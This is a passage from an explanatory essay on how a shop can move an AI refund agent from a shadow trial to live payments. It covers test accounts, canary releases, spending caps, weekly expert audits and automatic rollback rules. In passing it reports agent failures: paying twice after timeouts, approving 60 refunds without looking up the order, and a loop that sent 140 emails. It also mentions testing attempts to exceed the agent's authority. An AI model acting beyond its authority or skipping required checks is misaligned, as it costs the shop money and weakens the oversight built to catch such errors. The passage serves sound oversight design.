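There is a strong case for using the shadow stage to test the refund agent's judgment. The hard part of its job is deciding whether a customer deserves a refund, since paying one takes a single call to the payment service. If the agent accepted every photo as genuine, a shadow trial would show this before the shop lost any money. A silent trial was also enough to stop the first version of the Toronto kidney model.

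But suppose the payment service times out in one of every 200 payments even though the money has gone through, and the agent responds by paying again. At 71,000 approvals a year, the shop would pay about 355 refunds twice, at a cost of $14,200. The shadow trial would not reveal this, because it sent no payments and so none could time out. The number of relevant cases is zero, so the 3/n rule gives no limit on the error rate.

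GitHub's remedy is to let the agent write to a test account. The shop could run 300 payments there with deliberate timeouts and see whether the agent pays twice. Better still, it could set up the payment service to reject a second refund for the same order, so the agent's reaction to a timeout would matter much less. A clean result in the test account would still be no evidence that the agent has good judgment.

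The Mondaq article compares a pilot to vetting a job applicant and recommends tests that include tool failures and attempts to exceed the agent's authority. It also suggests measuring how many errors the human reviewers catch, which matters because their approval rates are weak evidence of how well they review the agent's work.

Shadow results therefore give much stronger grounds for rejecting an agent than for approving it. A log with 50 bad refunds is reason enough to stop, but even with a clean log, the agent's execution is untested. The shop should start with the shadow stage because it is cheap and harmless, and treat it as necessary but not sufficient for letting the agent act.

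How long a shadow trial should last depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If small refunds go wrong 1% of the time, a shop would lose about $120 to mistakes over 300 live refunds, and it would see how real customers react. Having experts review more shadow cases might cost more than that. The shop can also limit its losses without any evidence about the agent. If the software lets the agent pay out at most $1,000 a day and someone checks the payments every week, the shop can lose at most $7,000 between checks, even if the agent is completely broken. Spending limits don't prevent a single disastrous action, such as deleting the customer database, so a person should keep control of such actions however good the shadow log looks.

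### A decision for the refund agent

Suppose the shop wrote down its rules before the trial. An action type needs at least 500 proposals without a serious error. The agent's rate of wrong approvals may exceed the staff's by at most 2.5 percentage points, and its rate of wrong refusals by at most 1 point. The shop chose the 2.5-point limit by comparing the cost of extra wrong refunds with the savings in staff time. At 100,000 requests a year, 2.5 points would mean 2,500 extra wrong refunds of $40, or $100,000. The agent would take over about 60,000 small refunds that take staff five minutes each, which would save $125,000 at $25 an hour.

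The agent meets both margins, with upper limits of 2.0 and 0.7 points. By type of action, the decisions are:

| Action | Record in the trial | Decision | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up orders, deliveries and policy | Real reads throughout | Already allowed | Read-only access |
| Pay a refund of up to $50 | 600 proposals, no serious error | Promote | Original card only, one refund per order, 20 a day at first |
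| Pay a larger refund | 110 proposals, no serious error | Plan approval | The software runs only the payment that the person approved |
| Refuse a request | 290 proposals, at least 10 wrong | Advisory mode | Staff decide and reply |
| Write a message in its own words | None, because each run ended at the first write | Plan approval | A person reads it before it goes out |

Staff still handle refusals, although the agent made no more wrong refusals than they did. There were too few refusals to judge the agent by, a wrong one can bring legal trouble, and customers who leave without complaining don't appear in the record. Staff also handle any request that mentions an injury, whatever the amount.

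In the trial, the agent approved 60 refund requests without opening the order. The payment tool should therefore reject any refund unless the log contains a lookup of that order. The software should send the customer a standard confirmation only after the payment has gone through, so that nobody is told to expect a refund that isn't coming.

After the 300 test payments, the shop starts a canary release with 5% of the small refunds, about eight a day, which would take 37 days to reach 300 live payments. If there are no serious errors, the share rises to 25%, or about 41 a day, with a higher daily cap. After about 66 more days, the agent would have made 3,000 live payments, and if none had a serious error, the highest plausible rate of serious errors would be 0.1%. The shop then gives the agent the rest, except for a random 5% that staff continue to decide without seeing the agent's choice,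 so that the shop can keep comparing the agent with staff when customers or products change.

The shop also has to decide in advance what sends the agent back:

- A serious error stops all the agent's payments at once. It returns to shadow mode until someone finds the cause, and the count for that action restarts after the repair.
- A new model, new instructions, a new tool or a changed refund policy sends the new version to shadow mode. The old version may keep working in the meantime, unless the policy has changed.
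- Each week, experts check 100 random payments. If 12 or more are wrong, the agent returns to plan approval.
- If requests rise to one and a half times their usual number, staff take over the excess until someone knows why.
- If a payment has no complete record in the log, payments stop until the shop has found the gap.

The limit of 12 errors is based on the trial. Of the agent's 710 approvals, 25 were errors that staff disagreed with, and at most about 19 more were errors that staff also made, so roughly 6% were wrong at worst. At that rate, 12 or more errors would occur by chance in about one week in 60. If the rate doubled to 12%, the check would have a little over a 50% chance of catching the change in any given week, and about a 90% chance of catching it within three weeks. A stricter limit would catch a decline sooner, but it would also more often interrupt an agent whose error rate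 hadn't risen.

It is right to stop after one serious error in 3,000 payments, even though that result is statistically compatible with an error rate of 0.16%, which the shop might accept. Whatever caused the error may cause more the same day, like the loop that made Katta's agent send 140 emails, and a pause takes a few hours of staff time.

Utah requires written approval before its newer pilots may reduce human oversight. The shop can likewise have a manager sign each promotion. The software can stop the agent automatically for serious errors or missing records, since a manager would be tempted to delay stopping a popular agent when the shop is busy.

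The plan works only if staff can take the work back. The agent would handle about 164 small refunds a day, or nearly 14 hours of staff work. If the shop has dismissed the people who used to do it, it can't return the agent to shadow mode without leaving customers unanswered. It should keep at least two people who handle refunds regularly. The random 5%, the large refunds and the refusals would give them enough cases to stay in practice.
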